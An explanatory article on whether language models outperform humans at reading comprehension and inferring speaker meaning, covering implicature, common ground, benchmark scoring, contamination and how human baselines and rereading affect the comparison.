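# Whether language models outperform humans at reading comprehension and inferring what a speaker meant

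## What reading comprehension and speaker's meaning are

Reading comprehension is the ability to work out what a text states and what follows from it. Readers show it by restating the text or answering questions about it. Inferring a speaker's meaning, which is what a person intends to get across by an utterance, is a related but separate ability, because people often mean something other than what their words literally mean. Language models are computer systems trained to predict text, and usually trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. Psychologists, linguists and computer scientists have compared their answers with people's on both tasks.

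The text message "I'm outside. It's pouring." shows how the tasks differ. Its literal content is that the sender is outdoors and heavy rain is falling. A reader can infer that the rain is falling where the sender is, and that the sender is probably getting wet. If the recipient is upstairs and expecting a guest, the sender also meant something like "come down and open the door, quickly". If the recipient is making sandwiches for a picnic, the sender meant that the picnic is off. The speaker's meaning differs between the two cases, but the literal content and most of what follows from it stay the same.

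### The textbase and the situation model

The psychologist Walter Kintsch distinguished two things a reader builds from a text. The textbase consists of the propositions in the text and the links between them. The situation model is the reader's picture of what the text describes, including where things are, what caused what, and what the people want.

*Comprehension*, by Kintsch and Rawson, includes the example "Fred parked the car. He locked the door." The textbase holds two propositions, one about parking and one about locking, and the reader has to link "he" to Fred. Neither sentence specifies which door Fred locked. Readers use their knowledge that cars have doors to infer that it was the car's door, usually without noticing. Psychologists call this a bridging inference because it supplies a connection needed to make the sentences coherent. If the first sentence had been "Fred came home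 late", readers would have assumed that he locked the front door.

The boundary between the textbase and the situation model is slightly blurred. Kintsch and Rawson count simple bridging inferences as part of building the textbase, since a reader often cannot connect the stated propositions without them. The contrast is clearer between a reader who has only the textbase and one who also has a situation model. They illustrate this with a passage explaining that blood flows from the heart's upper chambers to the lower ones through valves that open one way, like trapdoors. A reader with a correct textbase could repeat this and say it was about valves. But a reader who never connected it to the layout of the heart could not draw correct conclusions about how the heart works, such as what would happen if a valve failed to close.

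Inferences also differ in how much effort they take, and readers do not make every inference a text allows. "Fred is taller than Mary and Mary is taller than Tim" implies that Fred is taller than Tim, but many readers will not work this out unless asked. Readers who see a sentence about dark clouds and then one about a downpour conclude that the clouds brought the rain, but they do not necessarily predict rain from the first sentence alone. A comprehension question can therefore prompt an inference that the person would not have made while simply reading, so a test score partly measures what readers can infer when asked.

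### What is said and what is meant

*The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (Ruis, Khan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of someone who is asked "Did you leave fingerprints?" and replies "I wore gloves." The reply is literally about clothing, but nearly everyone understands it to mean "no".

The philosopher H. P. Grice gave the standard account of how this works in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). He separated what a speaker says, which stays close to the conventional meaning of the words, from what the speaker implicates. An implicature is something a speaker suggests without saying it, which the listener works out from the words and the context. The reader who thinks of a car door is making a bridging inference to fill in a scene, while the listener who hears "no" is working out an implicature by inferring what the speaker intended them to conclude.

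Grice's explanation starts from the observation that conversation is normally cooperative. Speakers expect one another to give as much information as the exchange requires, to say only what they believe and have evidence for, to be relevant, and to be clear. Grice called these expectations maxims. The listener in the fingerprint case could use them to reason roughly as follows. The question was about fingerprints, and the reply is about gloves. The speaker doesn't seem to be refusing to answer, so the reply must be relevant somehow. Gloves prevent fingerprints, and the speaker can expect me to know that. The speaker has done nothing to stop me from concluding that the answer is "no", so that is what the speaker means.

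A speaker can also produce an implicature by openly breaking a maxim. In one of Grice's examples, a teacher writes a reference for a student who has applied for a philosophy job, and the letter mentions only the student's excellent English and regular attendance. The teacher obviously knows more than this and knows that the reader wants more, so the reader naturally concludes that the teacher thinks the student is no good at philosophy but would rather not write it down. The reader couldn't reach that conclusion from the literal content alone, because it depends on what the letter leaves out.

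One property that distinguishes an implicature from literal content is that the speaker can cancel it. If Juan answers an invitation to a Friday party with "I have to work", the host will take this as a refusal. If Juan adds "but only until six", he cancels the refusal without contradicting himself. *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of indirect cancellation. Bo offers to help, and Aya replies that Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks, which suggests that Bo could do it. Aya then adds that Cai must have gotten around to it by now. A listener who still thinks Aya is suggesting that Bo buy drinks has misunderstood the conversation, even if they understood her first reply correctly.

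What a speaker says can also be true while the implicature is false. A burglar who wore gloves but took them off to open the safe could truthfully say "I wore gloves" and still mislead the person asking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on implicature uses this difference to distinguish misleading from lying.

Even literal content depends on context. To know what a speaker has said with Grice's example "He is in the grip of a vice", a listener needs to know who "he" is, when the speaker said it, and whether the vice is a bad habit or a tool. Context also does not always settle what a speaker meant. When someone says of a friend with a new job at a bank that "he hasn't been to prison yet", the point might be that the friend is easily tempted or that his colleagues are crooks, and a competent listener might have to ask. Any test that scores one reading as correct needs to supply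 enough context to rule out the others.

There is some dispute about whether this theory suits language models. Gvoždiak (2025) argues in *Pragmatics beyond humans* that Grice's approach relies on assumptions specific to human beings, and favours accounts that treat interpretation as probabilistic. The objection seems strongest when the model is the speaker, since it is unclear what, if anything, a model intends. It has less force when a person wrote the message and a reader has to recover what that person meant. Grice also allowed listeners to grasp an implicature intuitively, without reasoning step by step, as long as an argument could replace the intuition. A correct answer is therefore evidence that a reader, human or machine, arrived at the implicature, but much weaker evidence of how the reader did so.

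### Common ground

The reasoning about gloves included the step "the speaker can expect me to know that". Grice listed this among the things a listener relies on. Both people must have access to the relevant facts, and both must know or assume that they do. This information is usually called common ground, meaning what the people in a conversation take each other to know and accept.

Two people can both know something without it being common ground. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) illustrates this with emails. Betty emails Fred and Barney separately to say she will be in town tomorrow. Both men now know this, but neither knows that the other does. If Betty instead sends them both a single email, her visit becomes common ground, and Fred can ask Barney "shall we take her to lunch?" without explaining who "her" is.

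On one definition, a fact is common ground between two people if both have the information, both have the information that both have it, and so on without end. The psychologist Herbert H. Clark, writing in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, points out that for two people the first four levels alone expand into 30 propositions (2 + 4 + 8 + 16), which nobody could plausibly check in the middle of a conversation. The philosopher David Lewis proposed an alternative that needs only a shared basis. This is an event, such as an agreement or a joint email, that is evident to both people and indicates to each of them both the fact itself and that the other has the same evidence. This definition is finite, and it fits the way people justify their assumptions about each other ("but we agreed on it this morning").

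Clark distinguishes two kinds of common ground by source. Communal common ground comes from belonging to the same community, such as English speakers, dentists or San Franciscans. It includes the fact that gloves prevent fingerprints, which even a stranger can use. Personal common ground comes from experiences that particular people have had together, including their earlier conversations. If two people have a usual place, their shared history lets them understand the question "The usual place?", but an outsider without that history can't tell which place is meant.

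Speakers sometimes exploit the gap between what their words mean and what they mean by them. Grice describes two adults who talk obscurely in front of a child, each counting on the other to understand and the child not to. The child might know every word and still miss what the adults mean. Readers of other people's messages, including language models and human test-takers, are in a similar position.

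### How a language model processes a passage

A language model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model, a large neural network, then takes in the whole sequence of tokens, including the passage and the question, and computes a probability for each token that might come next. The system selects one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the calculation, so each new token depends on the passage, the question and the answer so far. In the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) describe this as the most common type of language model, and note that the input can run to hundreds of thousands of words or more. If the passage fits within that limit, its exact wording stays available while the model answers, though the model can still fail to use the right sentence. Human readers, according to Graesser and Zwaan, usually retain the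 exact wording of only the clause they are processing, and Kintsch and Rawson put the capacity of short-term memory at about four chunks. A person who can no longer see the page answers from a situation model and whatever remains of the textbase.

### What "better than humans" could mean

The claim that language models read better than humans combines several questions, and they can have different answers.

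Whether a model outperforms humans depends partly on which humans it is compared with. A human baseline is the score of a stated group of people under stated conditions, and these groups vary a great deal. *Text Understanding in GPT-4 vs Humans* (Shultz, Wise and Nobandegani, 2024) compared one OpenAI model, GPT-4, with 40 adults without brain damage, who had listened to simple stories as the control group for a clinical test, and with students taking university and law school admission tests. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues recruited 90 people online, all with an undergraduate degree and a near-perfect record on at least 100 earlier studies. None of these groups is a random sample of adults. The result also depends on whether the model has to beat the group's average or its best member.

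Comprehension questions also differ in the kind of meaning they test. The clinical test that Shultz and colleagues used has eight yes/no questions per story, divided between stated and implied information and between main ideas and details. A single total would not show that a reader was excellent on stated details and poor on implied ones. Anyone can check answers about literal content against the text, but for implicatures, researchers generally rely on the judgement of linguists or other readers. That is a reasonable substitute, though only the speaker knows directly what they meant.

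Readers with the same average score can also differ in consistency, which means giving the right answer every time a question is repeated or slightly reworded. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions ten times, and both are right 90% of the time. One gets the same 90 questions right on every try. The other has a 90% chance of getting each question right on each try, independently of the rest, so it will get only about 35 questions right all ten times (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35). Ruis and colleagues put each of their test items into six differently worded templates because a model's answer can depend on phrasing that should make no difference.

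Finally, a comparison has to specify what the readers know about the speaker. In some of Ruis and colleagues' templates, Esther always asks the question and Juan always replies. Neither the models nor the human participants know anything else about them, so the comparison is fair, but it tests only how well each group understands strangers. A friend of Juan's might know that he never works on Fridays and use that to interpret his reply.

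## How models and people score on reading tests

In a reading test, readers answer questions about a passage, and a scorer compares their answers with an answer key. Most school and admission tests are multiple choice, which makes scoring easy but lets readers guess. Other tests make readers find the answer in the passage.

Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, paid online workers to write more than 100,000 questions of this second type about paragraphs from Wikipedia. One paragraph, about precipitation, contains the words "falls under gravity". The question is "What causes precipitation to fall?" and the answer in the key is "gravity". Because every answer is a stretch of words from the paragraph, a computer can do the scoring. It can count exact matches, or it can give partial credit with a measure called F1. F1 combines precision (the share of words in the answer that are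 also in the key) with recall (the share of words in the key that are also in the answer):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A reader who answers "under gravity" has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so the F1 score is about 0.67. The exact-match score is zero, even though the reader understood the sentence.

People lose points in this way too. Rajpurkar and colleagues had several workers answer each question and measured how well their answers agreed, which gave a human F1 score of 86.8%. For a revised version of the test, *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) gives human scores of 91.2% F1 and 82.3% exact match. *NewsQA* (2016), which introduced a rival test, used a different method and put human F1 on SQuAD at 80.7%. The human score on SQuAD therefore depends heavily on how researchers calculate it.

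### How models passed the published human scores

Language models reached these scores within a few years. *DeBERTa* (2020) lists results for several models on SQuAD's development questions. BERT, one of the earliest, got 84.1% exact match and 90.9% F1, roughly level with people. DeBERTa, a later model of similar design, got 90.1% and 95.5%.

Models also passed non-expert humans on GLUE, a broader collection of language tasks, little more than a year after its release, so Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) put together a harder collection called SuperGLUE. It includes questions about short passages and other tasks, such as deciding what a pronoun refers to. In December 2020 a larger version of DeBERTa became the first single model to pass the human average on SuperGLUE, scoring 89.9 against 89.8.

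That lead depended on the task and on how the scores were averaged. DeBERTa was well ahead of people on questions that require combining several sentences of a passage (88.2 to 81.8), but behind on pronouns (95.9 to 100) and on judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences (76.4 to 80). *How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (2021) recalculated the averages with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven performance more than an ordinary average. By that measure, people led 88.7 to 87.6, even against a stronger version of DeBERTa that combined several models.

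Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, found problems with comparing models' scores to people's. On most SuperGLUE tasks, models answered every test question but people answered a sample of 100. Some answers in the key were also wrong. For example, one passage says that shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the key says it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel. A careful reader would lose a point on this question, while a model might gain one by using accidental patterns it learned from the training questions.

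The specialised systems that were ahead of the published human scores in early 2023 had also trained on thousands of examples from the same tasks. Declerck and colleagues note that ChatGPT, the best-known general chatbot at the time, scored 86.8 without such training on SuperGLUE's yes/no questions about passages, where people scored 89.

### Distractor sentences

A system can also score well by looking for a sentence that resembles the question. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested for this by adding one sentence to the end of SQuAD paragraphs. In their example, the question is which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the paragraph gives the answer, John Elway. They added a sentence about a quarterback called Jeff Dean, who had jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". The added sentence is irrelevant to the question,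 but a system that had answered correctly without it changed its answer to "Jeff Dean".

A program produced most of these sentences. It replaced names, numbers and some other words in the question with similar or opposite ones, generated an answer of the right type, and turned the result into a statement. Online workers then fixed the grammar and removed any sentence that contradicted the real answer.

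For each question, Jia and Liang had up to five versions of the added sentence, and they scored each system on the version that lowered its score most. The average F1 of 16 systems fell from 75% to 36%. People fell from 92.6% to 79.5% under the same procedure, but much of that drop occurred because counting only the worst of up to five attempts lowers the score of anyone who makes occasional slips. With a single added sentence chosen at random, people fell to 89.2%, while the systems averaged about 47%.

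These systems predate modern language models, so their scores are not evidence about current ones. The experiment is still relevant because it exposed a weakness that ordinary SQuAD scores had not shown. The systems had seemed to be approaching human performance, but many of their correct answers depended on there being no similar sentence nearby.

### GPT-4 on a protected clinical test

Another weakness of most reading tests is that their questions and answers may appear in the enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet, used to train language models. Researchers call this contamination, and it means a model could give a correct answer from its training without working it out from the passage.

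In *Text understanding in GPT-4 versus humans*, the journal version of their 2024 paper, Shultz, Wise and Nobandegani (2025) largely avoided the problem by using the Discourse Comprehension Test. Speech and language pathologists use this test with patients who have brain damage, and they keep its stories and questions private. Each story is about 200 words long, at a fifth- or sixth-grade reading level, and mildly funny.

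In the story that Shultz and colleagues reproduce, some women hold a garage sale. A man asks for a lumpy old mattress that they were going to throw out, and explains that his "no-good father-in-law" is coming to stay and he doesn't want him to get too comfortable. The test has two yes/no questions of each type per story, for example:

- **Stated main idea:** Was the mattress in terrible condition?
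- **Implied main idea:** Was the man fond of his father-in-law?
- **Stated detail:** Did the women put up a sign at a shopping center?
- **Implied detail:** Was the man married?

In March 2024, Shultz and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 11 of the 12 stories, a total of 88 questions. The 40 adults in the comparison group had each heard five stories in an earlier study, giving 1,600 answers. GPT-4 answered 82 questions correctly and hedged on the other six, with replies such as "not specified". Shultz and colleagues preferred to count a hedge as half right, but also calculated the overall score with hedges counted as wrong. All six hedges were on implied questions, so the score for each category can be calculated both ways too.

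| Questions | People | GPT-4, hedges half right | GPT-4, hedges wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated (44) | 96.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Implied (44) | 90.5% | 93.2% | 86.4% |
| All (88) | 93.1% | 96.6% | 93.2% |

None of these differences between GPT-4 and people is statistically significant. For the overall comparison, the p-value is 0.20 with half credit and 0.97 without it. With half credit, the p-value is 0.19 for stated questions and 0.55 for implied questions. The test could hardly have shown that GPT-4 was better, because people scored close to the maximum. GPT-4 would have needed at least 87 out of 88 for the same statistical method to show a significant advantage.

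The result on implied questions depends entirely on how the hedges are scored. Half credit seems fair for a comparison with people who had to say yes or no, since GPT-4 would have got about half of the six right by guessing. But "not specified" would not help someone who wanted to know whether the man was married. Five of the six hedges were on implied details, which was also the hardest category for people.

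A correct answer did not always reflect a correct inference. One question was whether it was cold on the day of the garage sale. The women in the story had made iced tea and sat in the shade, so the correct answer was no. GPT-4 answered "no", but added that the story did not provide information about the temperature. It received credit, apparently without using the clues. Someone who had never heard the story might also have guessed correctly, because people don't usually hold garage sales in the cold.

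Shultz and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to summarise the stories. Its summaries were accurate but contained few inferences. When they asked it to include things the reader had to infer, it produced 54 inferences beyond those in the test, or about five per story. Some were fairly thin, such as that the women had shown community spirit. The study included no human summaries for comparison.

The garage-sale story had already appeared in a journal article, so it might have been in GPT-4's training data, but the other ten probably were not. Newer models may have been trained on all 11 stories, because Shultz and colleagues put their prompts, with the questions and correct answers, in a public data repository in April 2025. A perfect score from a current model would therefore be harder to interpret than GPT-4's.

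### Exam percentiles

Scores for people and models can differ more on harder tests. Kuo, Wu and Liao (2024), in *GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Bard, and Claude’s Performance*, tested four models on a Chinese reading test for fifth-graders with 55 multiple-choice questions. The 491 Taiwanese pupils tested averaged 67.4%. GPT-3.5 scored about the same (67.3%), Google's Bard scored slightly higher (70.9%), and Claude (78.2%) and GPT-4 (85.5%) scored well above the pupils. Kuo and colleagues presented the questions in batches of 10 to 15 because the models made more mistakes when given all 55 at once.

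OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4 with older and more selective groups of test takers. GPT-4 scored at the 93rd percentile on the reading and writing part of the SAT, which American colleges use for admissions, at the 99th percentile on the verbal part of the GRE, used by graduate schools, and at the 88th percentile on the LSAT, used by law schools.

These percentiles cover more than reading comprehension. The SAT score includes writing questions, and much of the LSAT consists of logical reasoning. Test-takers also aren't typical adults, since they are applying to universities and have usually prepared. GPT-4's ranking is therefore more impressive as a comparison with people in general, but it isn't a percentile among them. Percentiles are also ranks, so someone at the 98th percentile does not read twice as well as someone at the 49th. Shultz and colleagues describe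 the scores as roughly a 2:1 advantage for GPT-4 because the average test-taker is at the 50th percentile, but that ratio doesn't measure how much better GPT-4 reads.

OpenAI searched GPT-4's training data for text matching the exam questions and found 12% of the SAT questions, 25% of the GRE questions and 39% of the LSAT questions. Without those questions, GPT-4's percentiles on the SAT and GRE stayed the same, and its LSAT percentile rose to the 97th. This is decent but not conclusive evidence that seeing questions in training hadn't raised its scores, because the remaining questions might have been easier, and a search for matching text can miss a paraphrase of a question or a discussion of its answer.

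The problem is more obvious in a small follow-up by Shultz and colleagues, which used passages from a practice test that was available online with official explanations of each answer. They asked GPT-4 to answer 14 LSAT reading questions and justify its answers. GPT-4 answered all 14 correctly, with sensible explanations. One passage is about whether the seventeenth-century Dutch tulip craze was really a speculative bubble. An economist argues that paying a fortune for a rare bulb could make sense, because the buyer could grow and sell many cheap descendants. The reader has to find the closest parallel, which is a publisher who pays a great deal for a novel and then sells copies cheaply.

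### Models of 2025 and 2026 on new exams

An exam kept private until after a model finished training is a much better safeguard against memorised answers. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) used an LSAT released in April 2025, after the training cutoffs of all eight models in the study. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking got all 27 reading comprehension questions right, DeepSeek-R1 got 26, and a smaller model, QwQ-32B, got 25.

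On only 27 questions, a reader with a 90% chance of getting each one right would still get a perfect score about 6% of the time (0.9^27 ≈ 0.06). Ku also used 404 reading questions from ten older LSATs, which give a more precise estimate but may have been in the training data. The five strongest models scored between 96.3% and 98.5% on these, and QwQ-32B scored 93.8%. If memorised answers had raised the older scores, the five strongest models should have scored noticeably lower on the new test, but they didn't.

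Ku does not give separate human scores for reading comprehension, so the closest comparison is the whole test. Kimi K2 Thinking answered all 77 questions correctly, for a perfect 180. The median score among students admitted to Harvard Law School is 174, though some people do get 180, including the expert who reviewed part of Ku's training material. The strongest models of 2025 were therefore better at this test than nearly everyone who takes it, and as good as the best test takers. But two small models with seven or eight billion parameters got only 61% and 73% of the older reading questions right.

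In Ku's other experiments, rewording the instructions had no meaningful effect on the scores. Neither did shuffling the answer choices, so the strong models were not relying on a habit such as favouring option C. Ku also turned off the chain of reasoning that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 generate before they answer. This lowered their accuracy by up to eight percentage points, but mostly on the logical reasoning questions, so they could evidently answer most of the reading questions without extended reasoning.

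Newer models have taken South Korea's university entrance exam, the CSAT. Its questions are especially unlikely to have appeared in the models' training data. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the 2026 Korean CSAT Mathematics Exam* (2025) explains that the people who write and review the exam spend about 40 days beforehand in a confidential facility, without electronic devices or outside contact. About half a million people then take it on the same day.

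The 2026 exam was on November 19. The next day, *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math* (Jung, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 5.5 and the free version of ChatGPT had both answered all 28 English reading questions correctly. English is a foreign language for the candidates, so the Korean-language section is a better comparison with fluent readers. *수능 국어 문제 AI한테 던져줬더니 단 '2분' 만에 만점 맞았다* (김, 2026), a Korean news story from the afternoon of the exam, reported full marks for Claude on that section and 76 points for ChatGPT.

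These were journalists' trials rather than controlled experiments. Jung notes that the settings and use of tools differed between models, and a model that can search the web could find answers that people had posted after the exam. The perfect scores fit with Ku's results, but ChatGPT's score of 76 suggests that widely used chatbots don't all read equally well.

### Answering without the passage

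A new exam rules out memorised answers, but a reader might still work out the right choice without reading the passage. Wrong choices can be implausible, too extreme or inconsistent with one another, and a question may reveal what the passage is about. A reader may also already know the subject.

장 (2026), in *지문없이 문제만 보여줬는데도…AI, 수능 문제 다 맞혀냈다*, reported for a Korean newspaper that an AI system correctly answered four literature questions from the previous year's CSAT when given the answer choices but not the literary text. With five choices per question, random guessing would get all four right only 1 time in 625, so the result was almost certainly not luck. The system might have seen the year-old exam in training, known the literary works, or reasoned its way from the choices alone. Four questions are also too few to show how often this would work.

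Giving the same model a large set of new questions with and without the passages would show how much its success depends on reading. If it scored 98% with them and 25% without, on questions with five choices, nearly all of its success would depend on reading. A score of 70% without them would mean the test mostly measured something else. The studies that deal best with contamination did not make this comparison. None of Ku's experiments removes the passage, and Shultz and colleagues compared GPT-4 only with the 50% that random yes/no answers would earn, which is probably too low a baseline for questions like the one about the weather at the garage sale.

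The objection affects what the scores mean more than how models and people rank. Human candidates can also eliminate implausible choices, and test-preparation courses teach them how. But a model has usually been trained on far more text about subjects such as tulip markets and Korean poetry than any candidate has read, so it probably benefits more from questions that can be answered from background knowledge. Some of its lead on exam passages may therefore reflect that knowledge rather than reading comprehension.

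## How the choice of human readers and rereading changes the comparison

The rules researchers set for human readers can determine whether people or models do better. Two groups of researchers gave people the same short texts but reached opposite conclusions, partly because one group prevented some readers from looking back at the text.

### The dispute over who kissed whom

Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2023), in *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*, tested 400 people and seven language models on short texts about who did what to whom. One text reads "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary", and the question is whether Mary deceived Lucy, which she did. People answered about 90% of the questions correctly. GPT-4 got 83%, Falcon and Llama 2 got 66%, and the seven models together did no better than chance.

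The average score of the seven models is not very informative, since people wouldn't use all seven at once to read something, and the weakest, Google's Bard, scored below chance. Dentella and colleagues anticipated this objection and also compared the best model, GPT-4, with the best people. Fifty-one of the 400 people had perfect scores, but GPT-4 did not.

Rakshit, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements as Well or Better Than Humans*, gave the same questions to 120 new people. Half saw the text and the question on one page, while the other half read the text first, then saw the question and could not go back. An earlier version, Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025), *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans*, gives exact scores for Falcon and GPT-4, based on the one-word answers from the original study.

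| Readers | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People in the original study | about 90% |
| People in the retest, text in view | 85.2% |
| People in the retest, text out of view | 73.0% |
| Falcon | 76% |
| GPT-4 | 81% |
| o1-mini | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 100% |

The earlier version uses more than one name for the o1 model, but the published version specifies o1-mini, a smaller OpenAI model that generates a chain of reasoning before it answers. GPT-5 appears only in the published version.

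Rakshit and colleagues think the 73% is the better measure of natural comprehension. They argue that people usually take in language as it arrives, and that readers who can see the question can search the text for the answer, which is closer to solving a puzzle. This is a good argument about listening, but it is weaker for written messages, which people can normally reread. Comparing the 73% with the models' scores is also not like for like, because the models had the whole text available when they answered. Rakshit and colleagues acknowledge this difference and report both conditions.

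With the text in view, people still beat GPT-4 by about four percentage points and Falcon by about nine, though the margins were smaller than in the original test. The two newer models beat the average person with or without the text in view.

It is not clear why the new participants did worse than the original ones even with the text in view. Rakshit and colleagues point out that the original 90% included two very easy questions, such as whether a red door is red, meant to catch inattentive participants. But these made up only 5% of the questions, so even if everyone got them right, adding them would raise the new participants' score only from 85.2% to 85.9% (0.95 × 85.2 + 5), leaving about four points unexplained. Practice might account for some of the rest, because the original participants saw each question several times.

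### Errors that were reasonable inferences

Some of the answers marked wrong were not obviously wrong. One text is "Steve hugged Molly and Donna was kissed by Molly", and the question is whether Molly was kissed. The answer key has "no", but a reader might say yes because people who kiss someone often get a kiss back, a possibility Dentella and colleagues mention. Strictly, the text doesn't settle the question, so "no" is correct only if the reader assumes that nothing happened except what the text mentions.

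According to Rakshit and colleagues, 40% of the questions were about kissing, hugging or greeting. People made more errors on these than on the others in both the original study and the retest, and so did the two weakest models, Bard and Gemini. This suggests that some of the errors came from ordinary inferences about what people do. Such inferences can't explain all the errors, since most of the questions were about actions like avoiding or yelling at someone.

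The models had also written longer answers, which the original researchers had to score by hand. When one model replied that there was not enough information to tell whether Molly had hugged John, they marked it wrong because the answer key had "no". They also marked Falcon wrong for answering "yes" when the correct answer was yes, which looks like a simple mistake. Rakshit and colleagues recruited 350 people to check all 840 of these answers, and changed a score only if at least 80% of the people judging that answer disagreed with the score. This changed 191 answers from wrong to right and 54 from right to wrong, raising the models' accuracy on these answers by about 16 percentage points.

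But not every unexpected "yes" deserves credit. In another item, Mary kisses two people, and Mixtral, one of the seven models, answered that someone had kissed her, on the grounds that she was "involved in acts of kissing". Goldberg and colleagues treat this as a sound justification, but it reads more like confusion about who kissed whom, since the answer never mentions that people tend to return kisses.

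### The objection about unequal standards

Before the retest, Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) had argued in *Reply to Hu et al.* that researchers overestimate models by holding them to easier standards than they apply to people. They were responding to a paper on whether models can recognise ungrammatical sentences. Jennifer Hu, who led that paper, later worked on the retest.

In the original grammar experiment, people judged one sentence at a time. Hu and her colleagues instead gave models pairs of similar sentences and counted a model as correct if it assigned a higher probability to the grammatical one. Choosing between two sentences is easier than judging one alone. Leivada and colleagues reanalysed the data and looked for a single probability cut-off to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. The best cut-off classified only 60% of sentences correctly for one version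 of GPT-3 and 58% for another.

That is a harsh test, because a long grammatical sentence can easily be less probable than a short ungrammatical one. But their general point about equal treatment is right, and they found at least one clear case of generous scoring. The models had to reply "C" for correct or "N" for incorrect. One instead completed the sentence and added a C, giving "I will be meeting with John and Karen C", and received credit, though a person who did that would probably have lost the point.

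*Language in Vivo vs. in Silico* (2024) adds that using a model's internal probabilities to argue that it is human-like is paradoxical, since researchers can't apply the same method to people. This objection applies to one result of the retest, in which Rakshit and colleagues found that Llama 2 gave the correct answer a higher probability than the incorrect one on every puzzle question, although its written answers had often been wrong. The result is evidence that the model had the relevant information, but a user would have received the written answers. The perfect scores of o1-mini and GPT-5 don't depend on this method.

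Measuring models by the probabilities they assign does not always make them look better, either. In *Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning*, Karakaş (2026) used Turkish sentences such as one about the bodyguard of a fashion model who ran away from reporters. The grammar allows either person to have run away, but the fashion model is the more likely one. The choices of 86 Turkish speakers shifted strongly towards whichever reading was more plausible. Three language models, the largest with 30 billion parameters, shifted weakly, unreliably or in the wrong direction. Some of the gap may come from the method, because the people answered a question, while Karakaş compared the probabilities that the language models gave to two continuations. The strongest models might also do better.

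Equal standards also require scoring models and people against the same answer key. Murphy, Leivada and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT*, tested o3-mini-high, a later reasoning model from OpenAI. They counted it as a failure when the model accepted "Fewer athletes have been to Beijing than I have". Linguists consider this sentence ungrammatical because it compares a number of athletes with nothing that one can count. But Goldberg and colleagues' 120 participants gave a similar sentence about people going to Russia an average rating of 4.85 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 7 meant fully grammatical. Most people would probably also have failed by the linguists' standard.

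### What rereading does for people

In the retest, keeping the text in view reduced the error rate from 27.0% to 14.8%. Some of that improvement probably came from people searching the text for the answer once they knew the question. But readers also go back over a text when they have misunderstood it. Researchers study this with garden-path sentences, whose opening words suggest the wrong structure, such as "While the boy washed the dog barked loudly." Most readers first assume the boy washed the dog, then have to revise when they reach "barked".

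In *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025) showed people sentences like this one a word at a time, for 400 milliseconds per word, so they couldn't go back. Each person read one test sentence and had five seconds to answer a question about it. People got 95.4% of simple questions right, such as whether the deer ran into the woods, but 37.0% of questions aimed at the misreading. The best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, got 78% of those, but the researchers gave it the whole sentence at once, along with worked examples.

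The 37% also mixes two kinds of error. For the sentence about the dog, "no" is clearly the right answer to whether the boy washed it, because "the boy washed" on its own means that he washed himself. People got 30% of questions like this right, and 64% when the sentence began with the dog barking, so the misleading word order lowered accuracy considerably. Another question asked whether the man hunted the deer in "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods." Again "yes" counted as wrong, but the man may well have been hunting that deer, and Amouyal and colleagues accept that the accurate answer is "not necessarily". People scored 13% on sentences of this kind, and only 20% when the clauses came in the easier order. Most of those errors therefore had little to do with the garden path and were plausible guesses about the situation, like the guess that somebody kissed Molly back.

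Practice also affects human scores. In earlier experiments, where each person answered many questions, participants scored 86% rather than 64% on the reordered sentences about washing and similar actions. Amouyal and colleagues suspect that those participants had learned what the questions were testing.

Eye-tracking shows when people go back. Researchers often describe how unexpected a word is by its surprisal, which they calculate from the probability a language model gives the word after the words before it:

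surprisal = −log₂(probability)

A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of about one in a thousand has a surprisal of 10 bits. *Prediction as a basis for skilled reading* reports that people were more likely to look back at words with higher surprisal.

*Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty in language comprehension* (2026) analysed the eye movements of 368 people reading six types of difficult sentence, each paired with a similar but easier one. Surprisal, a measure of how unexpected each word is, accounted for the effects of difficulty on forward reading but not on rereading. Rereading therefore seems to depend on something other than how predictable the words are, presumably the work of fitting them into a different structure. This makes it harder to treat rereading as cheating on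 a comprehension test, because it is part of how people come to understand difficult sentences.

### Why better prediction is not the same as better reading

In *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, Oh and Linzen (2026) explain that early language models matched human reading times more closely as they got better at predicting words. From about 2022, better prediction made the match worse. More powerful models predict words better than people do, so they underestimate how much people will slow down.

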